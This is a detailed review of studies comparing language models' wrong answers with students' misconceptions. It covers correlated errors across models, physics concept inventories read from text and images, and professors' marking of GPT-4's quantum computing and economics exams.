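In their example, 30% of students choose B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D, all wrong answers. A model that chooses B scores 1, and one that chooses C scores 20%/30%, or 0.67. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would also score fairly high, averaging 0.72, because even D scores 0.5. The models' average scores of 0.73 to 0.80 with the options shown are therefore, by themselves, weak evidence that they share students' misconceptions.

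The share of a model's wrong answers that matched the students' most common wrong answer is easier to interpret, because picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. When the models saw all four options and chose a letter, the rates ran from 49% to 59%. When Liu and colleagues instead scored each answer's text separately, without showing the model the other options, the rates fell to between 39% and 44%. The table shows five of the ten models.

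| Model | Wrong answers, options shown | Chose students' favourite | Wrong answers, text scored alone | Chose students' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 2,116 | 39.0% |
| LLaMA 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 2,079 | 38.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 794 | 56.5% | 1,630 | 41.3% |
| LLaMA 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 1,352 | 43.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 1,323 | 42.6% |

When the answer options were shown, the largest Qwen model made a quarter as many mistakes as the smallest, but its mistakes were slightly more like those of students. Still, about two in five of its wrong answers were not the wrong option students chose most often. That option is also not always well established, because questions were included if at least 50 students had answered them and more than 5% of those students were wrong. As few as three wrong answers could therefore determine which wrong option counted as the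 most popular.

Liu and colleagues also compared the probability a model gave each distractor with the share of students who chose it. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 when the prompt included the options, but only between 0.13 and 0.18 when each answer's text was scored alone. They suggest that showing the options brings the model closer to what students do, since students compare the options with one another.

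The scoring method may explain some of the drop. Scoring a text alone measures how probable its wording is after the question, so an answer in ordinary words can score well whatever it means. It is also a poor way to get answers out of a model. Qwen 72B made three times as many mistakes under this method, and many of the extra ones may be noise from the scoring.

The drop could also mean that part of the resemblance to students comes from the options themselves. A distractor may attract both students and models because it looks like the correct answer or sounds more technical than the others, even if neither holds a mistaken idea. If a model had learned a misconception from its training text, the mistaken answer should remain fairly probable when the other options aren't shown. The correlations of 0.13 to 0.18 are consistent with only a small effect of this kind. A better test would be to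 collect free-text answers from students and models, then have people sort them by misconception without knowing which came from a model.

Two other results suggest that models can imitate student errors only loosely. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026), several models wrote distractors that resembled one another's but not those written by people. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), open models simulated school students answering mathematics questions. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real students on 31% to 47% of questions, only modestly better than chance. In both studies, however, the models were asked to produce other people's mistakes, which is different from making their own.

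### Comparing models that are all wrong

If models from different companies made random errors, they would rarely agree on a wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same option on questions both got wrong.

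On HELM, the average was 0.60. Random choice would give one third, because each question has three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 0.42, compared with 0.127 for random choice. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' differences from human ratings were also correlated, though such ratings are partly a matter of opinion.

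Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for company and architecture. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, while coming from the same company added about 2 points. Choosing two good models from different companies therefore gives limited protection against shared errors.

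Some models may agree because they are connected in some way. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but the answers of models that agree this closely are hardly independent evidence of a shared misconception.

Ding later found similar patterns in newer models, comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 15 questions (67%). The figure was 10 of 14 (71%) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 (50%) for Claude Opus 4.7. The rates expected by chance, given each model's tendency to favour certain letters, were 31%, 38% and 27% respectively. The samples are small, and the Opus result could be chance.

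*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on three frontier models from different providers that judged other models' answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

A standard formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to voting, converts such a correlation ρ into an effective number of independent votes:

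N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 independent votes. By the same formula, the three judges count as about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent votes.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

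### Other reasons for the same wrong answer

Manrique and colleagues reported that models which failed a question chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average, and they described these errors as shared misconceptions. Their list of the ten hardest questions gives reason to doubt that description. At most one model answered each of these correctly, yet the researchers did not trace any of the ten failures to a common mistake about the law. Two questions referred to a document that the models had not seen, and one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. Two had the correct answer "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a more specific option instead. Others were ambiguous or depended on a disputed doctrine or the details of a case. One had an option that contradicted itself, "thirty percent (10%)".

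*A distractor that would tempt anyone.* Test writers try to make wrong options attractive, so some agreement comes from the question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to subtract this part. They gave 38 models five attempts at each question in ten benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and TruthfulQA. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They then estimated how much agreement to expect, using the pair's error rates and how often the other 36 models agreed when they were wrong on the same question. The corrected score is

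κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the observed rate is 0.40 and the expected rate is 0.30, κ is 0.14. κ averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the least alike, so some pairs share errors for reasons beyond the appeal of the distractors. But the correction also removes any misconception that all 38 models share. It cannot separate such a misconception from a cleverly worded option, because both make the other models agree.

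Changing the question can help distinguish a shared misconception from a random mistake. If a model makes the same mistake when it has no answer options to choose from, the wording of a wrong option cannot be the cause. A tester can also ask about the same idea in a new situation to see whether the mistake recurs, or change a few words so that the misconception no longer applies, as TruthfulQA does in its control questions.

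Models trained on the same web text can share an error whether or not many people believe it. For example, if many websites copy a wrong date from one reference page, every model may repeat it, although hardly anyone believes it. Agreement between models therefore can't show whether an error is a common misconception. Only evidence about people, such as student answers, can show that.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as causes, but did not separate their effects. The figure probably overstates how far the models share mistaken beliefs, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two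 forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

Models can also share an error because the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. If the key is wrong, models that give the correct answer will all be marked wrong. This affects the most accurate models most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and every model answers those 20 correctly. The key then accounts for 5% of the errors of a model with 400 marked errors, but 40% for a model with 50. Accurate models would therefore appear to share more errors even if their real mistakes had nothing in common. The regression by Kim and colleagues cannot rule this out, because it describes the models, not the questions.

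Fortuna and Bertalanič checked how much faulty answer keys mattered in their estimation test. They flagged the 29 of 529 questions on which the models agreed closely with one another but differed from the key by a factor of at least about 30. Only four of these had an answer that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical shared error by only 5.3%, so faulty keys were not its main cause. The rule would also flag a misconception that all the models shared, so someone should read each flagged question to see why the models differ from the key.

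Ding found a question in GPQA-Diamond where the answer key gives B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered D. The four models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong. Someone who knows the subject would have to decide which.

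## Do models fail physics concept tests the way students do?

In 2023, physics teachers who gave concept tests to ChatGPT recognised many of its wrong answers as ones their own students gave. Later studies of newer models, which could read diagrams as well as text, mostly found mistakes that students seldom make.

### ChatGPT takes a physics course

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on the homework, lecture quizzes, programming exercises and final exam of a first-year course at Michigan State University. Kortemeyer graded the work like a student's and gave it about 55% overall, enough for course credit but below the grade average required to graduate.

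ChatGPT also scored 18 out of 30 (60%) on the Force Concept Inventory, which is the suggested threshold for a beginner who has just grasped Newtonian mechanics. Several of its wrong answers fitted a well-known misconception about "impetus", in which an object immediately moves in the direction of a new force, regardless of its earlier motion, and returns to that earlier motion when the force stops. In other answers, an active object, such as a person pushing, exerted a greater force than the passive object. Kortemeyer suspected that the training text included undergraduate discussion forums with incorrect physics, but could not check this.

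Wheeler and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same inventory eight times in 2023. It scored 51% on average, and its results varied widely by topic.

| Topic | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's third law | 4 | 88% |
| Newton's first law | 8 | 63% |
| Superposition of forces | 4 | 63% |
| Types of force | 12 | 50% |
| Kinematics (describing motion) | 7 | 23% |
| Newton's second law | 4 | 19% |

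Each question has five options, so random guessing would average 20%. ChatGPT scored close to that on kinematics and Newton's second law, although it correctly explained that a truck and a car exert equal forces on each other when they collide.

### Correct theory, wrong application

ChatGPT made different errors in two responses to the question about the hockey puck kicked at right angles to its path. After the kick, the puck keeps its original velocity of 3 metres per second and gains the 4 that the kick alone would have given it. These velocities form two sides of a right-angled triangle, so the new speed is the length of the third side, √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres per second. In one response, ChatGPT correctly reasoned that the puck keeps its original velocity because there is no friction, but then added the two speeds as plain numbers to get 7. In another, it treated the kick as a lasting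 force that bends the puck's path into a curve.

Wheeler and Scherr (2023) describe this as a general pattern in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, the conference version of the study. ChatGPT's answers were consistent with accurate theory but often went wrong when it applied the theory to a particular case. In a chemistry question from the longer version, someone adds water to a sugar solution and takes a half-litre sample. ChatGPT explained that more water lowers the concentration, but then concluded that the sample would hold as many sugar molecules as before, when it would hold fewer.

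### How strong was the resemblance?

The wrong options in the Force Concept Inventory come from students' mistakes, so nearly any wrong answer will look like a misconception, even if a program chose it at random. To show that ChatGPT shared a misconception with students, researchers would need to find the same mistake recurring across attempts and related questions.

The puck answers don't fit that description well. Kortemeyer's ChatGPT made a third mistake on the same question, besides the two that Wheeler and colleagues quote. It chose the option in which the puck has only the speed of the kick, which would be 4 in the example above.

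West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, interpreted the errors differently from Wheeler and colleagues. The older model, GPT-3.5, got 15 of the 30 questions right at the first attempt. West judged that almost all of its 15 wrong answers came with explanations that seemed random or contradicted themselves, whereas a person's mistake often follows logically from a false premise. When West asked for ten new answers to each question, the answers varied significantly on about a third of the questions, so by the repetition test, many of the errors were closer to random errors than to misconceptions. Changing irrelevant details, such as replacing a steel ball with a rock, was more likely to change GPT-3.5's answer on questions it got wrong.

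One question asks where a ball goes if its string breaks while someone is swinging it in a circle. West described the ball as moving north at that moment, so it should continue north in a straight line. GPT-3.5 correctly stated that the ball leaves along the tangent to the circle, but it then said the tangent pointed east and chose an option in which the ball starts north and curves west. West suggested that the word "tangential" is associated with circular motion in physics texts, but that there is no reason for either to be associated with "north".

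*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports a similar pattern in problems on special relativity. Early models consistently used the standard Lorentz transformation, a formula for converting measurements between moving observers, where the problem required its inverse. The researchers suggest that the standard version is far more common in physics texts. The error is systematic, but its likely cause is the familiarity of a formula rather than a mistaken idea about motion.

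GPT-4, released in March 2023, made few of these mistakes. It got 28 of the 30 inventory questions right on the first attempt. One of its two wrong answers would have been correct with air resistance, and it corrected that answer once West told it to ignore air resistance.

West then asked GPT-4 about similar physics in everyday language. A toddler's toy truck had gone farther than a small car when pushed off a table, and West asked whether this was because the truck was bulkier. GPT-4 agreed and said that the truck had more momentum. If air resistance is negligible, the distance depends on how fast a toy leaves the table, not on its mass, so it is more likely that someone pushed the truck harder. GPT-4 had answered the inventory's question on this idea correctly, so a high score on the test did not mean it would avoid the mistake in conversation. West tried only three informal questions,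 and noted that other wordings had produced better answers.

When prompted, GPT-4 could also reproduce known student misconceptions that it did not show by default. Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, compared its answers with those of 121 engineering students in Germany. GPT-4's answers changed when the researchers told it to answer as a student with a specific misconception, but not when they told it to answer as a member of a particular group of students. The changed answers resembled real students' answers in some respects.

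### When models have to read the drawings

The early studies replaced the drawings with written descriptions, because ChatGPT could not read images until October 2023. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) gave GPT-4 a screenshot of each of the test's 26 questions 60 times. GPT-4 scored 42% on average, close to the 47% average for 471 students taking a high-school-level course.

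Despite the similar averages, the model and the students had different weaknesses. Polverini and Gregorcic checked 780 responses for whether the physics and mathematics were correct and whether the model had described the graph correctly. The model reasoned correctly in 70% of responses but read the graph correctly in only 31%. Among the wrong answers, 59% combined correct reasoning with a misread graph. In Polverini and Gregorcic's teaching experience, students tend instead to see the graph but not know what to do with it.

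For one question, about how far a lift travels in three seconds, the researchers replaced the graph with a written description. With the graph, GPT-4 chose the right method every time but reached the right answer in only 10% of attempts. With the description, it answered correctly in all 60 attempts.

GPT-4 also made mistakes after reading an image correctly. On a question that 70% of students got right, it was right only 5% of the time. It correctly described a horizontal line on a velocity graph, which means constant velocity, but then answered that the object has a constant, non-zero acceleration. It had just explained that such an acceleration would change the velocity. Students often confuse velocity with acceleration, so the answer alone could look like a student's mistake, but Polverini and Gregorcic found the contradictory explanation quite untypical of students.

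In *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations* (2024), Polverini, Melin and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4o, a newer model, on a 31-question test of electricity and magnetism. It scored 67% when they marked the content of its answers, compared with 53% for 12,214 university students. When they marked only the letter it chose, it scored 60%. Sometimes it worked out the correct direction but then named the letter of another arrow. A researcher who compared only the letters with students' choices could therefore mistake a labelling error for a misconception.

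The researchers examined 420 responses to the 14 questions on which GPT-4o did worst. It misread the drawing in 32% of the responses and gave an incorrect physics law or rule in only 14%. The most common problem was misapplying a correct rule to the arrangement in the drawing. For example, physicists use the right-hand rule to find the direction of a magnetic force by pointing their fingers and thumb in set directions. When GPT-4o stated the version for a force on a moving charge or a current, it was correct 95% of the time, but it then misapplied the rule in 70% of those cases. Some of its instructions described an anatomically impossible hand position.

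Polverini and colleagues considered many of the errors untypical of students, such as placing a marked point on the wrong side of another. They relied on their teaching experience because they had no record of students' reasoning on the test. Students also struggle with the right-hand rule, especially when loops of wire are drawn in perspective, so errors with that rule distinguish models from students less clearly than simple left-right errors do.

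### Fifty-four tests in 35 languages

In a much larger study, *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 inventories from PhysPort, a website for physics teachers. The tests covered 35 languages, and GPT-4o answered each question three times. It averaged 71% on the English versions. Across all languages, it beat the published averages for undergraduates in 69% of the comparisons the researchers could make.

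GPT-4o correctly answered 81% of text-only questions, 79% of those with a drawing it did not need, and 49% of those that required the drawing. In the question about the ball on a string, the options appear only in the drawing. GPT-4o answered it correctly once in 96 attempts across 32 languages and chose the same wrong path 88 times, although its explanations were often reasonable. GPT-4 had answered this question correctly in 2023, when West described the options in words.

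GPT-4o often repeated the same wrong answer. When two of its three answers were wrong, they matched 66% of the time, compared with 25% if it had chosen randomly among four distractors. When all three were wrong, they were identical 53% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Questions that were hard for it in English also tended to be hard in other languages. These patterns suggest systematic error, but Kortemeyer and colleagues did not check whether students preferred the same distractors.

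The 2025 study describes AI systems' difficulties as uncharacteristic of students, citing the two earlier studies by Polverini, Gregorcic and their colleagues. Polverini and Gregorcic also co-wrote the 2025 study, so this description is not independent confirmation of their earlier work.

### Had the models seen the tests before?

A model trained on a concept test and its answer key could score well without understanding the physics. Its remaining errors might then be weak evidence of how it handles new questions.

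In *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) argued that the Force Concept Inventory was probably not in ChatGPT's training text. Physics educators keep the solutions behind passwords, many copies online are scanned images, and answers usually appear separately from the questions. West also searched the index of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages used to train models, and did not find the websites most likely to hold the solutions. Kortemeyer changed the scenario and the order of the options in one question, and ChatGPT still answered it correctly.

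Neither check is conclusive. Kortemeyer's check covered only one question, and ChatGPT was also trained on text from outside Common Crawl. *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) notes that the inventory also appeared in a 1997 book by the physicist Eric Mazur. Kortemeyer and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4o had seen some of the 54 inventories they used, though they thought this was less likely for the obscure ones.

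### A test that was not online

The best way to avoid this problem is to use a test that cannot have been in the models' training data. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues did so in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, published in May 2026. Their 21 multiple-choice questions concern relative motion, such as how a moving boat looks from a bridge. Neither the questions nor the answer key had appeared online when they ran the tests, between December 2025 and January 2026. The physics is in ordinary textbooks, so only the questions were new to the models.

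GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, each answered every question 30 times from screenshots, for a total of 1,890 responses. The comparison group was 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento who had taken the same test.

| | Average score | Questions right every time | Questions right less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
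| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode off | 73% | 10 | 5 |

The students averaged 62%.

The models had to describe the drawing, reason about the physics, and then choose an option. Tufino and colleagues marked each step separately, recording a visual error if the description was wrong, a reasoning error if the physics was wrong, and a coordination error if the chosen option did not follow from the reasoning. Nearly all the Gemini models' errors began with a misread drawing, while GPT-5.2 made all three kinds of error.

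### Why GPT-5.2 always got the drone question wrong

In question 4, Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes in a boat. A drone takes off and flies to the opposite bank, and the question asks how its speed as seen by Alice compares with its speed as seen by Roberto. About 84% of students correctly answered that it looks faster to Alice. In all 30 attempts, GPT-5.2 answered that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds of the boat and the drone.

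The drawing shows the drone flying across the river at right angles to the boat's path. Suppose the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3. Seen from the boat, the drone crosses the river at 4 while falling behind at 3, so its speed is √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres per second. The speeds form the same right triangle as in the hockey-puck question. Whatever the drone's and boat's speeds are, the hypotenuse, which is the drone's speed seen from the boat, is longer than the side for the drone's speed across the river.

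GPT-5.2 described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction, and its answer would be correct for that path. If the drone moved along the river at 2 metres per second, it would look slower from a boat moving at 3 and faster from a boat moving at 5. Tufino and colleagues therefore marked all 30 responses as visual errors with correct physics. The students' most common mistake was instead about relative motion itself, with 9% thinking that the speed would be the same for both observers.

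The written descriptions of the drawing ruled out a firm misconception about adding velocities, but a researcher who saw only the answer letters GPT-5.2 chose might have concluded that it had one.

Wording caused a similar problem in question 1, which GPT-5.2 got wrong in 97% of attempts. The English translation used "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity that the original Italian phrase lacks. When the researchers replaced it with "attached", GPT-5.2's error rate fell to 20%. The scores above use the new wording.

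### Did the models choose the students' favourite mistakes?

Tufino and colleagues list the wrong option that each model and the students chose most often on each question. In 20 cases, a model got a question wrong at least once, and in 7 of these its most common wrong option matched the students'. If each question had three wrong options, as question 4 does, choosing among them at random would produce about the same number of matches.

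In each of the 7 matches, the model also chose the shared wrong option fairly rarely, in 23% of its attempts or fewer. In all 10 cases where a model chose one wrong option more than a quarter of the time, the students' most common wrong answer was a different one. On question 20, for example, Gemini 3 Pro chose B in 87% of attempts, while the students' most common wrong answer was A.

The sample is small, and the cases are not independent, since three of the matches came from the same question. The result also differs from the earlier one for Qwen and LLaMA models, whose wrong answers matched the students' most common wrong answer more often than chance. Those models received the questions as text, so they could not misread a drawing. On the three questions where GPT-5.2's errors were mainly in the physics (1, 17 and 21), its most common wrong answer matched the students' only on question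 1. Three questions are too few to settle whether conceptual errors alone resemble students' errors.

Tufino and colleagues also compared how widely the answers were spread, using a measure called Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers that went to each option. If every answer is the same, H is 0, as it was for GPT-5.2 on question 4. Gemini 3 Pro split its answers to that question 40%, 40% and 20% between three options, so its entropy was 1.52. An even split between four options would give 2. Over the 21 questions, each model's answers were more concentrated than the students', and a statistical test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 0.5% for each model.

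The test does not show that the models' errors were unlike students' errors. It counts correct answers as well as wrong ones, so a model that is nearly always right will have low entropy whatever mistakes it makes. It also compares 30 attempts by one model with single attempts by 267 people. A student with a firm misconception might also choose the same wrong option 30 times. The choice of wrong options and the written explanations are better evidence of a difference.

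### What changed when GPT-5.2 could reason

The main comparison put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage because it ran with reasoning mode off, while the Gemini models used their default reasoning setting, which was high. Tufino and colleagues wanted to set the temperature to 0.7 for every model, and OpenAI's software allowed this only with reasoning mode off. When they repeated the test with GPT-5.2's reasoning mode on, its average rose from 73% to 85% at the medium setting and 86% at the high one. The table shows the share of correct answers on the six questions GPT-5.2 had done worst on.

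| Question | Main error with reasoning off | Off | Medium | High | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Drawing | 0% | 7% | 13% | 84% |
| 15 | Drawing | 7% | 60% | 90% | 21% |
| 16 | Drawing | 3% | 23% | 13% | 39% |
| 17 | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| 20 | Drawing | 10% | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| 21 | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% | 81% |

Reasoning almost eliminated the physics errors on questions 17 and 21. On question 17, about a pendulum in free fall, GPT-5.2 had sometimes concluded that the weight would move in a straight line, then chosen a parabola as the closest option. With reasoning on, it was right every time. The drone question hardly improved, because the model misread the picture and then reasoned from that misreading. However, question 15 improved greatly even though its errors had also been visual, so reasoning can sometimes overcome a misreading.

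The failures also depended on the model version. Gemini 3 Pro got question 20 right in 13% of attempts. Google withdrew that model in March 2026, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the question right every time in a later check at a temperature of 1.0. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on question 4, getting it right 17% of the time, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

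Tufino and colleagues also marked the explanations given for correct answers, and some of these explanations were wrong. Question 16 asks about the water surface in a container sliding down a rough slope. In one response, GPT-5.2's explanation had the water tilting more steeply than the slope, which is impossible here. The model then misread the drawings of the options and chose the correct one by accident.

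On question 15, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the drawing in 23 of 30 responses and Gemini 3 Pro in 25. Both still chose the correct option every time, because the misreading affected only one of the wrong options. A student who asked either model to describe the picture would usually have got a false description along with the right answer.

Kortemeyer had found the same problem in 2023 when marking ChatGPT's final exam by hand. ChatGPT scored 14 out of 30 (47%) on final answers alone, but five of its correct answers came from flawed reasoning. Another five answers were wrong only because of arithmetic, and Kortemeyer would have given them substantial partial credit. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so marking the working would have given a total between 46% and 50%.

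## What did professors find when they marked a model's exam?

University exams ask for calculations, proofs and arguments, so marked answers show more than which option a model chose. In April 2023, professors Scott Aaronson and Steven Landsburg published GPT-4's answers to their own exam questions, with their marks and comments. GPT-4 got a B on Aaronson's quantum computing questions and 4 points out of 90 on Landsburg's economics questions.

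### GPT-4 takes a quantum computing final

In *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!*, Aaronson tested GPT-4 on the 2019 final from an honours undergraduate course at the University of Texas at Austin. As far as he knew, the exam had never been online. GPT-4 had one attempt at each question, at a temperature of 0.2. Justin Yirka, a teaching assistant on the course, marked the answers as he would a student's, and Aaronson added comments.

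GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100. The students had averaged 74.4, but many who were struggling had dropped the course before the exam.

GPT-4 did best on true/false and conceptual questions, where many students had struggled most. It did worst on calculations, where it often chose the right method but made mistakes applying it. When a reader asked whether students make the same mistakes, Aaronson replied that he had probably seen something similar to each mistake. But he said it was "wildly uncommon" for people to be so much better at concepts than at calculations. If GPT-4 had mainly absorbed popular misconceptions about quantum computing, it should have done worst on the conceptual questions.

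GPT-4 made a typical slip on a question about Shor's factoring algorithm, which asked for the smallest positive exponent r such that 2ʳ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 105. GPT-4 correctly worked out that 2⁶ is 64. Squaring 64 gives 4,096, which is 39 × 105 + 1, so the answer is 12. But GPT-4 wrote that 2¹² leaves a remainder of 16, and gave 24 as its answer. It got full marks for a later part of the question, where it applied the theory correctly to this wrong number.

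GPT-4 also made some conceptual errors. One question concerned the CNOT gate, which flips the second qubit if the first is 1 and can entangle the two. Physicists describe the process that produces a gate with an operator called a Hamiltonian. GPT-4 wrote that a Hamiltonian that is a product of one operator on each qubit could never produce an entangling gate. But the CNOT gate has a Hamiltonian of exactly this form. One factor picks out the case where the first qubit is 1, and the other flips the second qubit. Yirka gave the answer no marks because GPT-4 had "got the main idea wrong".

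### A correct verdict with an unrelated explanation

Aaronson and Yirka marked only the verdict on the true/false items, as they did for students. GPT-4 got 17 of the 20 right. It usually answered with a single word, but it explained its verdict on an item about the CHSH game.

In this game, Alice and Bob each receive a random bit and must reply with a bit, without communicating. They win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case their replies must differ. If both always reply 0, they win in three of the four cases, and no strategy does better without quantum effects. The item stated this limit of 3/4, and GPT-4 correctly answered "true".

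The model's explanation was about the no-cloning theorem, which states that nobody can make an exact copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The theorem is real, but it does not explain the limit of 3/4. Yirka and Aaronson marked the item correct but called the explanation "nonsense".

One reader suggested that GPT-4 would have done better if the prompt had asked for the explanation before the verdict, because an explanation written after the verdict cannot have helped to produce it.

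### A matrix whose probabilities add up to more than one

Another answer got full marks until readers checked it. The exam described two qubits in the state

|ψ⟩ = (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩)/√3

and asked for the reduced density matrix of the second qubit. This is a table of numbers that predicts every measurement on the second qubit when nobody looks at the first. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1, so their sum, called the trace, must be 1.

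To find the matrix, group the terms by the value of the first qubit. If the first qubit is 0, the second is in |0⟩ + |1⟩. If the first is 1, the second is in |0⟩. Each case contributes a matrix, and the factor 1/√3 becomes 1/3 when squared:

ρ₂ = (1/3)[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + (1/3)[[1, 0], [0, 0]] = (1/3)[[2, 1], [1, 1]].

The trace is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. You can easily check the diagonal without matrices. The outcomes 00, 01 and 10 are equally likely, and the second qubit is 0 in two of them and 1 in the third.

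GPT-4's answer was (1/3)[[2, 1], [1, 2]], which has a trace of 4/3. The mistake was in the first step, where GPT-4 wrote a matrix for both qubits together that gave the outcome 11 a probability of 1/3. That outcome is impossible because |11⟩ is not part of the state.

Yirka gave this answer 5 out of 5. After readers pointed out the problem, Aaronson reduced the mark to 1, giving credit only for knowing what kind of calculation to do. The total fell from 73 to 69.

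The markers missed a clue in the next part of the question, which asked for the entanglement entropy. This depends on two numbers called the eigenvalues of the matrix. Yirka's comment gave the correct values, ½ ± √5/6, but the matrix he had just accepted has eigenvalues of 1 and ⅓. GPT-4 gave ⅓ and ⅔, which add up to 1, as they should, but are not the eigenvalues of the correct matrix or the accepted one.

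Readers also found a mistake in an answer that kept its full marks. In a question about comparing two quantum states, GPT-4 wrote that ¼ × 2² equals ½, when it equals 1. An earlier mistake in the working cancelled this one, so GPT-4 still reached the correct answer of ½. Aaronson had commented "HOLY CRAP, LOOKS CORRECT!" The reader who listed these errors, known only as Alex, thought a full re-marking would lower the total slightly.

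### Errors that might come from a slogan

One of the three wrong true/false answers looks more like a misconception. The question was about quantum key distribution, in which two people use qubits to agree on a secret key and can detect an eavesdropper by the disturbance she causes. GPT-4 wrongly answered "true" to the statement that if the eavesdropper knows only that a qubit is either |+⟩ or |−⟩, she cannot learn which without altering it.

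The two states are

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

The states |+⟩ and |−⟩ are orthogonal because their inner product is ½(1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = 0. Someone who knows that a qubit is in one of two orthogonal states can find out which without disturbing it. Eve can apply a Hadamard gate, which turns |+⟩ into |0⟩ and |−⟩ into |1⟩, read the result, and apply the gate again to restore the original state. Key distribution is secure because the sender also uses |0⟩ and |1⟩, and Eve doesn't know which pair a qubit comes from. The inner product of |0⟩ and |+⟩ is 1/√2, not 0, so no measurement can reliably tell them apart.

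The popular slogan that measurement always disturbs a quantum system would lead to GPT-4's answer, but this is an interpretation that Aaronson and Yirka did not suggest. GPT-4 gave only one word, so the answer could also have been a guess.

In an extra-credit question, Alice and Bob each held a string of n bits and had to find out whether both strings had a 1 in the same position by exchanging only about √n·log n qubits. GPT-4's method used about n√n qubits, which is far too many. GPT-4 then declared the two quantities equal, based on the false claim that "each qubit can represent log n bits of information".

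GPT-4's claim was wrong because a qubit cannot carry that much information. The previous question had cited Holevo's theorem, which implies that Alice needs n qubits to send n bits to Bob. The claim resembles a misconception Hu, Li and Singh found among students, that N qubits hold more information than N bits. But GPT-4 made the claim only when its count did not match the target in the question, and Aaronson treated the miscount as a slip at the end of a mostly sound answer.

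No exam question was directly about the slogan "trying all answers at once". But GPT-4 accepted the correct statement that Grover's algorithm takes about √N steps to search N items, which contradicts the slogan.

### Four points out of ninety

Landsburg's nine questions came from recent finals in a second-year course at the University of Rochester. He published GPT-4's answers in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) on his blog, The Big Questions. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 points, and an older version of ChatGPT had scored 0. In the comments, Landsburg put the median student score at around 75%.

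Landsburg blamed all of GPT-4's errors on misunderstandings of basic concepts. Repeating a general statement from a textbook often leads to the wrong answer on his questions.

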